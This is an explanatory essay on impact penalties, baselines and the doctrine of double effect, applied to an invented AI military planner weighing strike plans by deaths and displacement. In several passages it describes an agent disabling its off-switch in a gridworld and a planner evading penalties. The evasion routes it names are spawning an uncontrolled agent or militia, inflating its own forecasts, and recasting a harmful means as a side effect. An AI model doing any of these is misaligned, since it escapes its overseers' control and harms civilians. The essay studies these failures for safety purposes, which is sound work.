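Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, which are tiny video games played on a board of squares. Turner and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability and with no penalty in five of them:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
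| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the crate world, five random auxiliary aims were enough. Attainable utility passed all five tests, but this is weaker evidence for the method because the two methods also used different baselines and only one penalized improvements. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same design choices. The agent that passed also had a perfect model of its world, and a version that had to learn from experience disabled the off-switch.

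The future-task bonus worked well on small boards, but its exact form quickly became too hard to compute. In one game, the agent collected coins from a board with boxes in the way, and each box it jammed against a wall counted as a side effect. With two boxes and two coins, an agent without the bonus caused two side effects per game, and one with the exact bonus caused none. With three of each, the exact method ran out of memory, but an approximate version cut side effects from three to about one per game.

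### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which coloured dots live, die and spread according to fixed rules, so one careless move can destroy a pattern far away. The agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others. It earns no points for green patterns, and the researchers measure how much it disturbs them.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. It made the agent somewhat safer on calm boards, though a large penalty made it stop working on its task. On boards with "spawners", which produce new dots at random, the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy the spawners so that nothing would change. A planner with a similar penalty might try to stop refugees from going home because their return would change the map.

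*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility in SafeLife with a single auxiliary aim. A small neural network, trained on observations of the agent moving at random, produced this aim, which was unrelated to green patterns.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
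| Build patterns on an easy board | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns on a crowded board | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

Turner and colleagues suspect that one meaningless aim worked so well because destroying patterns makes most aims harder to achieve, so almost any aim can be used to detect the damage. They were surprised that four or eight aims worked worse than one, and they could not fully explain it. They mostly tested agents on the boards used for training, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on a greater variety of boards. On two of the four tasks, the simple penalty on changed squares prevented more damage than theirs, but it also reduced task performance more.

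These results are good for a game, but similar reductions in a war would still leave a great deal of harm. If a penalty cut Plan A's 3,000 deaths to 39% of that number, as it did with the side effects near spawners, 1,170 people would still die. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

### What researchers have built since

All of this work dates from 2018 to 2020, and its agents were small programs that learned one game by trial and error. Later researchers have applied parts of it to language models. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaces the auxiliary aims with ratings from other models.

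Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, use a simpler descendant of this approach. They label each software tool by whether it only reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or makes an irreversible change. An agent must ask the user before making an irreversible change, such as sending an email. They trained small language models to follow such rules, but the models applied them only partly to tools they had not seen. Labels are much easier to produce than reachability figures, and they suit an office assistant. They would help a campaign planner less, because nearly every strike is irreversible and a commander who had to confirm every one might soon stop reading the requests.

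*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) took its design from the gridworlds and shows why some penalty is still necessary. Nine language models drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. Hitting a rock used 10 units.

Every model avoided almost all the rocks, but the share of animals they ran over ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%, even though the instructions said the team would also be scored on its morality. When the researchers removed that part, all six of the reasoning models they compared ran over more than 84% of the animals. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised one model's rate from 4% to 39%, although the moral instruction was still there. The setting is a toy farm, and these models may give more weight to people than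 to opossums. But they reliably avoided the harm that carried a specific penalty, while their treatment of the harm without one depended on a few lines of text.

### The invented operation with two auxiliary aims

Suppose staff give the planner the auxiliary aims of reaching a ceasefire and returning refugees to their homes. For each plan, the planner estimates how fully it could achieve each aim afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are invented too.

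| | Ceasefire | Return of refugees | Scaled penalty | Score with λ at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | – |
| Plan A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.615 | 0.592 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.154 | 0.723 |
| Plan C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.077 | 0.512 |

For Plan A, the calculation is:

penalty = (|0.2 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.7|) / (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.615

score = 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.615 = 0.592

Plan B wins, although nobody has assigned a value to a death or a displaced family. The method can also reject Plan A2, which empties the region. Suppose a ceasefire would be worth 0.5 after Plan A2, but the return of refugees only 0.1, because 900,000 people would have to come back to towns without water or power. Plan A2 then scores 0.631 and loses to Plan B.

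However, the result depends on the choice of aims. If staff had listed only the ceasefire, Plan A2 would have scored 0.817, beating Plan B's 0.717. Turner and colleagues' random aims worked in small worlds where most goals depend on the same few objects. In a real country, a random aim such as raising the wheat harvest in a distant province might be just as attainable after Plan A2 as before it.

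Plan C loses about 0.04 points for making a ceasefire easier to reach. That is too little to change the ranking, but a better peace plan would lose more. For example, a hypothetical Plan D might be a lasting settlement, brokered by a neighbouring country, that has a 0.90 chance of stopping the rockets and raises both auxiliary values to 1. The changes add up to 0.7, the same as for Plan A2, so the planner would score both plans at 0.631 and rank the settlement level with A2's mass expulsion and below Plan B.

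Penalizing only losses would fix this, and Plan D would win with 0.90. But it would also remove the penalty that restrains a planner from making itself harder to switch off or gathering more forces under its control. That restraint may be weaker than it looks. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument that a machine can avoid the penalty for gaining power by creating a second agent that it doesn't control. A planner might do something similar by arming a friendly militia. Staff could penalize improvements only on aims that measure the planner's own power, and penalize only losses on aims such as peace. But they would then have to specify which changes are good, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

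### Do the assumptions hold in war?

A penalty on change makes sense if the world is already roughly as people want it. Somebody put the vase where it stands, so moving it is probably a mistake. The assumption fails in the border region, where rockets kill people every year. It still holds for much of what the bombs might hit, because people did want the water pumps, the schools and the port where they are. A penalty on change would rightly protect these, but it would apply equally to destroying a pump and destroying a rocket launcher unless the task reward distinguished between them.

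The method also works best when the task needs little change. A robot can cross a room without breaking anything, but even Plan B displaces 100,000 people. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a further difficulty in worlds where small actions have large and unpredictable results. Almost any action there looks like a huge deviation, so the machine does nothing. If its designers lower λ until it acts, the penalty may no longer stop a real disaster. War seems to be such a world, since one stray shell can end a truce.

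The planner must also be able to work out what remains attainable. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states. This is infeasible for a country, since even its successor could not handle three boxes and three coins. Attainable utility needs only a few aims, but the planner must forecast how well the best possible effort toward each would go. Forecasting a ceasefire under ideal diplomacy is presumably harder than forecasting refugee numbers, which forecasters have often got badly wrong. If the planner estimated Plan A's combined loss on the two aims at 0.45 instead of 0.8, Plan A would rank first.

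Lindner and colleagues argue that designers can't avoid making judgments about value. They imagine a machine that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that makes a small amount of poison over one that makes a large amount of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the penalty still measures the waste's mass rather than its harm. A planner penalized for each square metre of building it destroyed would likewise prefer hitting a small clinic to hitting a large empty warehouse.

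### Are preserved options a usable stand-in?

The best argument for these methods is that leaders need only a rough substitute for the costs they forgot, not a complete theory of value. Keeping options open is a reasonable substitute. A prime minister who discovers in the third month that she cares about the port can still act on that if the port exists. Options also matter to people who otherwise disagree. Naiff and Goel observe that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a momentous act, though not on whether it was good. If one member of a coalition would accept 200 deaths and another 5,000, they might never agree on a limit, but they could agree that emptying a region is a drastic change.

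However, the formulas measure the planner's options, not those of the people it affects. Plan B would get the same score if it killed 6,000 people instead of 600, as long as a ceasefire and the return of refugees stayed equally achievable. Killing refugees could even make the second aim easier to achieve if the planner measured success by the share of surviving refugees who return.

A more capable planner makes this worse. Naiff and Goel warn that a powerful enough agent can do great harm and still be able to achieve its goals. Suppose a superhuman strategist negotiates so well that, after Plan A, it could still attain 0.55 on the ceasefire and 0.65 on the return of refugees. The penalty falls to 0.077 and Plan A wins with 0.862, although the bombing and the 3,000 deaths are unchanged. The strategist's greater skill has almost eliminated the penalty in the situation where people would need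 it most.

Measuring preserved options is therefore a poor replacement for penalties on deaths and displacement, which apply however skilful the planner is. It is more useful as an addition, because it may pick up a harm that nobody listed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the machine could also ask its designers for guidance when a deviation is large. For Plan A2, the planner could report that the figure for returning the refugees had dropped from 0.7 to 0.1 and ask whether the government accepts that. This would work even if the 0.1 were only roughly right. For Plan D, the planner would be reporting a change that the government wants.

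## What should a plan be compared with when the war is already under way?

The choice of baseline hardly matters in a quiet room with a vase, because nothing changes unless the robot changes it. But in a war, enemies, allies and civilians also change the world every day. The table for the invented operation contains two baselines: the time before the rockets began, when nobody died, and a year of rocket fire without an operation, in which 500 people die. Once an operation has run for months, a planner could also compare each order with the world as it was that morning.

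### Three baselines and their faults

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the machine began work.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the machine had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the machine had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small games. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The machine has to cross the restaurant and can do so just as quickly without touching the belt. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so a machine that had to preserve the options available in the starting state took the dish off the belt. They call this interference. Both inaction baselines prevented it, because the customer would have eaten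 the sushi even if the machine had done nothing.

In another game, the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end, and the machine earns points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the machine had done nothing, so an intact vase can count as a deviation from the inaction baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the machine lifted the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own effects to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevented it by penalizing each change only once, when it happened.

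The stepwise baseline did best overall in these games, but in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended against it because of delayed harm. If a machine drops a vase from a tower, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the machine is never penalized for it. Developers can fix this by simulating what would happen if the machine stopped acting after the drop, and penalizing it for the broken vase in advance. But this creates a problem when the machine could still prevent the harm. For example, a machine might open the front door to go shopping on a windy day, when the wind will knock over a vase unless the machine closes the door behind it. The machine receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Under the inaction baseline, closing the door would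 lower the penalty.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but a form that people want. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind.

### The same faults in war

A prewar baseline penalizes the planner for everything the enemy destroys. This gives the planner a reason to protect towns, but also to widen the war. For example, it could lower its penalty by attacking a militia that has nothing to do with the rockets but is about to blow up a bridge. The penalty also counts the 60,000 people whom the rockets have already displaced. If 10,000 of them have found work in the capital and want to stay, the planner could lower its penalty by forcing them back to their villages.

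An inaction baseline requires somebody to decide what inaction means for an army. Lindner and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Suppose that six months into Plan B, government troops are guarding a town where a militia would kill 5,000 people if the troops stopped. Under a stepwise baseline that counts only losses, any order that leads to fewer than 5,000 deaths carries no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a milder version of this problem, in which a machine driving on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed if the machine had done nothing.

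Simulating inaction can also make a good plan look terrible. The planner might order ambulances to evacuate a hospital's patients from a combat zone. If the simulation assumes that all activity stops after the first order, the patients end up stranded on the road. The planner would be penalized for a disaster it was never going to cause, so it might leave them in the hospital.

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should represent what happens by default or a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues favor the default, however bad, because the machine did not cause those events, while Lindner and colleagues favor a safe policy. In the guarded town, a machine compared with the default would not be penalized for thousands of deaths, so a safe policy seems better. Officers could define it as holding current positions, continuing to guard and supply civilians, and starting no new attacks.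 Defining it would take expert work, and the policy might not stay safe as the front moved.

Some offsetting is valuable, such as repairing damage that would otherwise kill people. Suppose the planner orders a strike on a power station that runs a water plant's pumps. Without repairs, 200 people will die of disease over the next six months, and a repair crew could save 180 of them. Under an inaction baseline that starts before the strike, the repair cuts the planner's penalty from 200 deaths to 20. Under a stepwise baseline with simulated delays, the planner is penalized for all 200 deaths when it orders the strike, and the repair doesn't reduce that penalty. If the penalty covers changes of every kind, sending the crew adds a further penalty for the 180 lives saved.

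The same inaction baseline can encourage bad offsetting after a success. Suppose Plan C's talks end the rocket fire, foreign monitors keep the truce, and the planner collects its points after twelve months. Without an operation, there would be no monitors and the rockets would still be falling. If the penalty counts every difference from that world, the planner could then lower it by sending the monitors home and letting the truce collapse.

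Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete, such as every month without rockets. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the side effects of staying in such a state. In the border region, the planner might keep the rockets away with a permanent curfew. It would also lose reward if the government switched it off. Lindner and colleagues propose mapping which changes result from achieving the goal and letting the planner undo only the others. It could then repair the water plant but would have to leave the truce alone. Mapping these changes for a whole war would be much harder.

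### Plans A, B and C against two baselines

Plans A, B and C add 3,000, 600 and 200 deaths compared with the time before the rockets. Compared with no operation, Plans A and B add 2,500 and 100 deaths, while Plan C reduces deaths by 300 because it saves people the rockets would have killed.

Plan A causes 2,400 more deaths than Plan B, and Plan B causes 400 more than Plan C, whatever the baseline. So if the penalty rises with deaths and falls with lives saved, every fixed baseline gives the same ranking. The baseline affects the ranking only if the deviation measure treats lives saved differently from lives lost.

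Suppose the prime minister would accept at most 10 deaths for each percentage point of success. This is stricter than the earlier penalty, which treated 100 deaths as equal to one point. The scores are:

| | Prewar baseline | No operation, every change penalized | No operation, only losses penalized | No operation, credit for lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −2.10 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
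| Plan B | 0.20 | **0.70** | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Plan C | **0.35** | 0.25 | 0.55 | **0.85** |

Choosing Plan B over Plan C means 16 more deaths for each point gained, so by her own standard she should choose Plan C. A planner that penalizes every change picks Plan B instead, because it penalizes Plan C for saving 300 people. A planner that penalizes only losses doesn't penalize Plan C for saving them, but it doesn't reward the rescue either, so it still picks Plan B.

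The figure of 500 deaths is uncertain. It could be the average of an 80% chance of a lull with 100 deaths and a 20% chance of an escalation with 2,100. If Plan B led to 600 deaths either way, it would add 500 deaths in a lull and none in an escalation. A measure that counted only losses would penalize it for 400 expected deaths instead of 100. Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing probabilities instead of single histories, but they knew of no working method based on the idea.

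### What philosophers compare a war with

Just war theory, the traditional theory of when war is morally permissible, includes two tests that compare a defensive act with an alternative. McMahan explains in *Proportionate Defense* that the proportionality test compares the act with doing nothing about the threat, while the necessity test compares it with other ways of averting the threat. In the invented operation, Plan B passes the proportionality test if stopping the rockets is worth 100 additional deaths. Plan A passes the necessity test only if its extra ten points of success are worth another 2,400 deaths. Plan A could be proportionate and still fail the necessity test because Plan B exists.

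Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) gives an example of comparing a war with doing nothing. If a war to remove a dictator would kill 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would otherwise kill 100,000, the net saving of 90,000 lives is what matters. His earlier article, *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, describes this baseline as continuing to act as one would have if no just cause for war had arisen.

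But a country that doesn't go to war will do something else. Gregory Kavka suggested comparing the war with whatever the country would most likely do instead. Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim objected that this comparison would make almost any war proportionate if the country would otherwise commit genocide. Hurka therefore rules out wrongful alternatives. He also considers two countries planning identical wars. Without the war, one would spend the money on its poor and the other on tax breaks for its rich. He thinks the generous country should not need a stronger case for war, so he compares both wars with "the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted". David Mellow's *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion* (2006) also argues that the baseline needs a moral condition.

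McMahan thinks Hurka's baseline, a country's least beneficial permitted alternative, is arbitrary. That alternative might be to collect debts from poor countries. Going to war instead would spare them the debt collection, but McMahan sees no reason why that should help to justify killing bystanders. He thinks proportionality should count only the harms a war causes and the relevant good it does, above all by preventing harm that others would cause.

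The dispute matters for a planner because "inaction" could mean that nobody ever switched the planner on and human officers ran the war instead. If their air force would flatten the border region and kill 10,000 people, Plan A would appear to save 7,000. A moral condition would exclude that comparison.

Another possibility is to compare a plan with what people are entitled to. The border villagers are entitled to live without rockets, and the families near the launchers are entitled not to die in air strikes, so this baseline has no deaths. It is useful for deciding who owes compensation. But Hurka rightly removes only the acting country's own wrongs from the baseline. If the baseline also left out the enemy's rockets, stopping them would no longer count as a benefit.

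A net figure also doesn't show who killed whom. Of Plan B's 600 deaths, the government's strikes might cause 450 and rockets 150. Compared with no operation, the government would have killed 450 people and saved 350 others, for a net loss of 100 lives. Hurka gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. If killing someone counted twice as much as saving someone, the weighted loss would be 550.

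### Deaths that have already happened

A long war raises the question of whether past deaths should count in deciding whether to continue. McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, imagines a war whose aim could justify 1,000 civilian deaths. After 1,000 civilians have died, the army has not achieved the aim, but reliable evidence shows that it could do so with 500 more deaths. On what he calls the Quota View, the war must stop, even if only one more bystander would die. On the Prospective View, only future deaths matter, so the war may continue. McMahan finds the Quota View appealing but defends the Prospective View. The reasoning behind the Prospective View, as Uzan (2020) describes it, is that nothing can bring back the dead, so if an aim was worth 10,000 lives at the start, it should still be worth 1,000 later.

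A stepwise baseline resembles the Prospective View because it treats past deaths as part of the present situation. A planner using it could keep forecasting that victory is just 500 deaths away. If it made that forecast six times and was wrong each time, 4,000 people would have died in a war that could justify only 1,000 deaths.

Staff can treat the deaths so far as a sunk cost and still use them to correct the planner's next forecast. If the planner forecast 600 deaths for the whole operation, and 1,000 people have died without success, the full toll will be at least two-thirds higher than forecast. If it now forecasts 500 more deaths, the same correction raises that figure to at least 833. The cabinet should see the corrected figure and the total deaths since the start before it approves another month.

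McMahan also thinks that success can partly redeem earlier losses, so that people have not died in vain, though he expects this to matter little in practice. Building this idea into a planner would be risky, because every death would then add to the case for continuing.

### War or containment in Iraq

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Chicago economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel compared the cost of war with that of continuing to contain Saddam Hussein. They estimated that containment cost the United States about $19 billion a year. Allowing for the chance that Saddam's government would fall on its own, they put the total at $380 billion in present value and concluded that war would be far cheaper.

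Containment at $19 billion a year would have cost $380 billion over 20 years, but at most $95 billion over five. A war costing $150 billion, the middle of Lawrence Lindsey's range, would therefore have been cheaper than containment if Saddam stayed in power for decades, but more expensive if he fell within five years. The comparison depended as much on the forecast of how long containment would last as on the forecast for the war.

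A later version of the study also counted Iraqi deaths and future dangers. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), the study concluded that the war might make sense once those dangers are included. The post praises the study for taking the costs of containment seriously, but doubts its assumption that leaving Saddam in power would raise the chance of a major terrorist attack by four percentage points a year. For every $100 billion of damage such an attack would do, that assumption adds $4 billion a year to the cost of peace. But the post also suggests that Iraq's civil war might eventually have broken out without the invasion.

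Comparing the war with containment was reasonable, because containing Saddam also cost money. But in 2006 Bilmes and Stiglitz put the war's cost to the United States at more than $1 trillion, not counting the deaths and destruction in Iraq. Subtracting the full $380 billion for containment would still leave more than $600 billion.

The length of the comparison matters just as much in the invented operation. Suppose that success stops the rockets for good, and failure lets them go on killing 500 people a year after the first year. The expected deaths are:

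| | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Plan A | 3,000 | 3,200 | 3,450 |
| Plan B | 600 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Plan C | 200 | 1,100 | 2,225 |

Over ten years, even Plan A saves lives compared with doing nothing, and over five years Plan B overtakes Plan C. Both results assume that the rocket fire would otherwise continue unchanged for years and that any success would last. Someone who wanted a war could therefore make it appear to save lives by choosing a long period and a pessimistic forecast.

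### Who chooses the comparison?

A government could also compare the planner's proposals with the plan its own officers had drafted. That plan is already written down, and the comparison would show whether the AI planner improves on it. But if the staff's plan would lead to 2,500 deaths, a measure that counts only losses would penalize Plan A for only the 500 deaths beyond that number. Officers who wanted approval for a violent operation could therefore reduce its penalty by first drafting a deadlier plan.

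A ceasefire is a stricter comparison. If a ceasefire would cut the year's deaths to 150, Plan B would add 450 deaths instead of 100. But a ceasefire needs the enemy's consent. Suppose there were only a 40% chance that the enemy would accept and keep it, and the rockets would otherwise continue. The expected toll would then be 360, and Plan B would add 240. Including a ceasefire in the comparison would at least require someone to estimate that chance before the bombing started.

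The philosopher Michael Walzer called proportionality "a fool's game", partly because the question "proportional to what?" has no single answer. McMahan (2024), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, replies that some acts are plainly disproportionate, such as throwing a grenade that saves one person from a murderer but kills 100 bystanders. The result is also clear in the invented operation, where Plan A leads to more deaths than Plan B whichever fixed baseline or period the government chooses.

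The prime minister and her cabinet should choose the baseline and the period, because that choice affects which deaths the government treats as its own doing. They should do this before seeing the planner's proposals, or they may pick the comparison that makes their preferred plan look best. Intelligence analysts who did not work on the plans should then forecast what would happen without an operation. If the planner made that forecast itself, it could escape the penalty by predicting 3,000 deaths from rockets instead of 500, and nobody could prove the prediction wrong after the operation.

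## Can the doctrine of double effect separate war aims from side effects?

The penalties on deaths and displacement measure how much harm a plan does, regardless of whether the harm is a means to the plan's goal or a side effect. Many people think this distinction matters. They judge a general who kills civilians to frighten a government into surrender more harshly than one who kills just as many while bombing an arms factory. The doctrine of double effect turns this judgement into a rule, under which a harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend can be permissible even where the same harm, if intended, is not.

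The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who asked whether people may kill in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes his answer that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention", provided that he uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers developed this into four conditions:

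1. The act itself is good, or at least not wrong.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Philosophers usually explain the doctrine with two bombers. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) describes two pilots who each bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital and destroy both. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children in the hope that the enemy will surrender, and he hits the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to demolish the hospital. The doctrine forbids the terror bomber's raid but permits the tactical bomber's if enough depends on it, although both raids kill the same children and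 win the same war.

Not intending a harm does not fully excuse attackers who foresee it. Michael Walzer argued that they must also accept more risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. Plan B does much better than Plan A by this standard, since the government loses 60 more of its own soldiers and spares 2,400 civilians.

### A plan as a chain of causes

Staff could turn the doctrine into a template by drawing each plan as a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows from every action to its results and on to the aim. The template would forbid any harm on the path to the aim, since that harm is a means, and the planner would use a penalty to weigh harms that branch off the path, which are side effects.

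Plan A's bombs destroy rocket launchers, which stops the rocket fire. They also kill civilians, but nothing else in the plan depends on those deaths. After staff penalized deaths, the planner found Plan A2, which cuts off water and power so that the residents leave, then bombs the empty region.

| | Main harm | Place in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3,000 deaths | Side effect of bombing launchers | Weighed |
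| Plan B | 600 deaths | Side effect of bombing launchers | Weighed |
| Plan C | Hardship under the blockade | Means, if the hardship brings the enemy to talks | Forbidden in that case |
| Plan A2 | 900,000 people displaced | Means of keeping deaths low | Forbidden |

The template catches Plan A2 only if staff end the chain at the planner's whole score. Plans A and A2 both have a 0.90 chance of success, so emptying the region doesn't help stop the rockets. On a diagram that ends at the stated aim, the displacement would therefore look like a side effect. It becomes a means once the diagram includes the penalty on deaths, because the planner lowers that penalty by driving people out.

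Plan A2 saves 2,500 more lives than Plan A, and a defender might argue that it moves people for their own safety, as a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient. But surgeons ask their patients first, and Plan B saves nearly as many people as Plan A2 while leaving 800,000 more in their homes.

The result for Plan C is harder to accept. If the blockade works by making civilians miserable until their leaders negotiate, the template rules out the plan with the fewest deaths but does not rule out Plan A. The template would allow a blockade that only kept out rocket parts.

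### Formal versions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine's conditions in a formal logic so that a program could check them. An action passes if nothing forbids it, its total value exceeds a set threshold, the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect brings about a good one. To check the last condition, the program removes from its description of the world everything that involves the people or objects in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it.

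They tested the program on two versions of a standard puzzle, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. Both actions save two people and kill one, but only the switch passes. If the program removes the person from the side track, switching still saves the two, but without someone to push, nothing stops the trolley.

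Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a version for planning software. This version treats a harm as a means if one step of the plan requires the harm and a later step produces the benefit. It would flag Plan A2 only if someone had listed an empty region as a requirement for the bombing. Their logic can't handle uncertainty, so it can't represent a 0.90 chance of success.

A second approach infers what an agent intends from what would change its choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts by defining an outcome as intended if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still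 light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Ward and colleagues proved that every intended outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. This supports the template in only one direction, because an outcome can lie on such a path without being a reason for the decision.

The test gives a clear result for Plan A2. With deaths penalized, Plan A2 scores 0.85 and Plan A scores 0.60. Now suppose that the residents were certain to leave before Plan A's bombing too, which would cut its deaths to 500:

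score of Plan A, with the region already empty = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

Plan A is now just as good as Plan A2, so the planner intended the displacement. It didn't intend the 3,000 deaths when it first chose Plan A. Deaths didn't affect a plan's score then, so Plan B would still have scored 0.80 if it too had been guaranteed to kill 3,000 people.

However, the answer depends on which alternative staff use. If they compared Plan A2 only with Plan C, they could guarantee Plan C the same 0.90 chance of success, giving it a score of 0.88. That guarantee alone would make Plan C better than Plan A2, implying that the planner intended only to stop the rockets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), whose definition Ward and colleagues built on, describe the same effect in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Their example is a man who takes a job that pays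 $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Staff should therefore compare a plan with the most similar plan that lacks the harm.

### What can a system that only ranks outcomes intend?

On these definitions, a planner can have intentions without having thoughts or wishes. Its intentions are the outcomes that explain why it ranked one plan above another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that a ranking isn't always enough to identify intentions, because people value some outcomes that they don't intend. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but few intend to, because they know it is out of reach. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify that a system follows the doctrine if its inner workings are completely hidden.

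Ward and colleagues partly get around this by changing the situation and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By their definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

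Another of their tests shows how this method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But GPT-4 may have failed to recognise the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it more cautious. Similarly, a planner told that the residents had already left might change its plan because the news triggered a rule about evacuations.

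### The problem of closeness

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber doesn't strictly need anyone to die. He needs people to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, and his plan would have worked just as well if they then turned out to be alive. On this description, their actual deaths are a side effect. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

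Programmers face the same problem when they decide how finely to describe events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley puzzle in which the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley must hit the man on the loop to save the others. If the program has separate variables for the trolley hitting him and for his death, the agent intends only the hit. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Likewise, if "the region is empty" and "900,000 people are homeless" are separate variables in Plan A2, the planner intends only the first.

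Warren Quinn tried to solve this problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether they suffer harm as a result. The terror bomber meets both conditions, whether he needs the people he bombs to be dead or only to appear dead. Plan A2 also meets both conditions in its treatment of the residents, however many variables the program has.

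Quinn's version requires a greater benefit to justify harm to people whom an agent uses in this way, which makes it easier to build into an objective function than an absolute ban. With deaths and displacement both penalized, doubling the penalty for such harms would lower Plan A2's score from 0.67 to 0.49 and leave Plan B's at 0.72. Plan C could also remain an option even if its blockade worked through hardship. But the higher penalty would also apply to an orderly evacuation by bus, which deliberately moves people to suit a military plan, and most people would want a planner to prefer evacuating people to bombing them.

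Frances Kamm drew a finer distinction between doing something in order to cause an effect and doing it because the effect will occur. A host might give a party only because she expects her guests to help clean up, without giving it in order to make them clean. Kamm uses this distinction, which she calls the doctrine of triple effect, to permit turning the trolley onto the loop. This distinction would be hard to detect with the tests based on choices, since the host would cancel if nobody were going to help, just as she would if the cleaning were her purpose.

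### Could a planner make a means look like a side effect?

A template that forbids harmful means favors plans in which the same harm appears as a side effect. Suppose that cutting off the water to drive people out fails the test. The planner might then propose bombing the power station because it supplies a workshop that makes rocket parts. The water plant also loses power, 900,000 people leave, and the diagram shows their departure as a side effect. This can happen without any deception by the planner, because a search through thousands of plans will turn up some that pass only because of where the harm appears in the diagram.

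Staff could check by telling the planner that the workshop has its own generator. If it still plans to bomb the power station, the workshop wasn't the reason. They could also keep a penalty on displacement whether or not it is a means, so that the planner gains less by changing its plan to make displacement a side effect.

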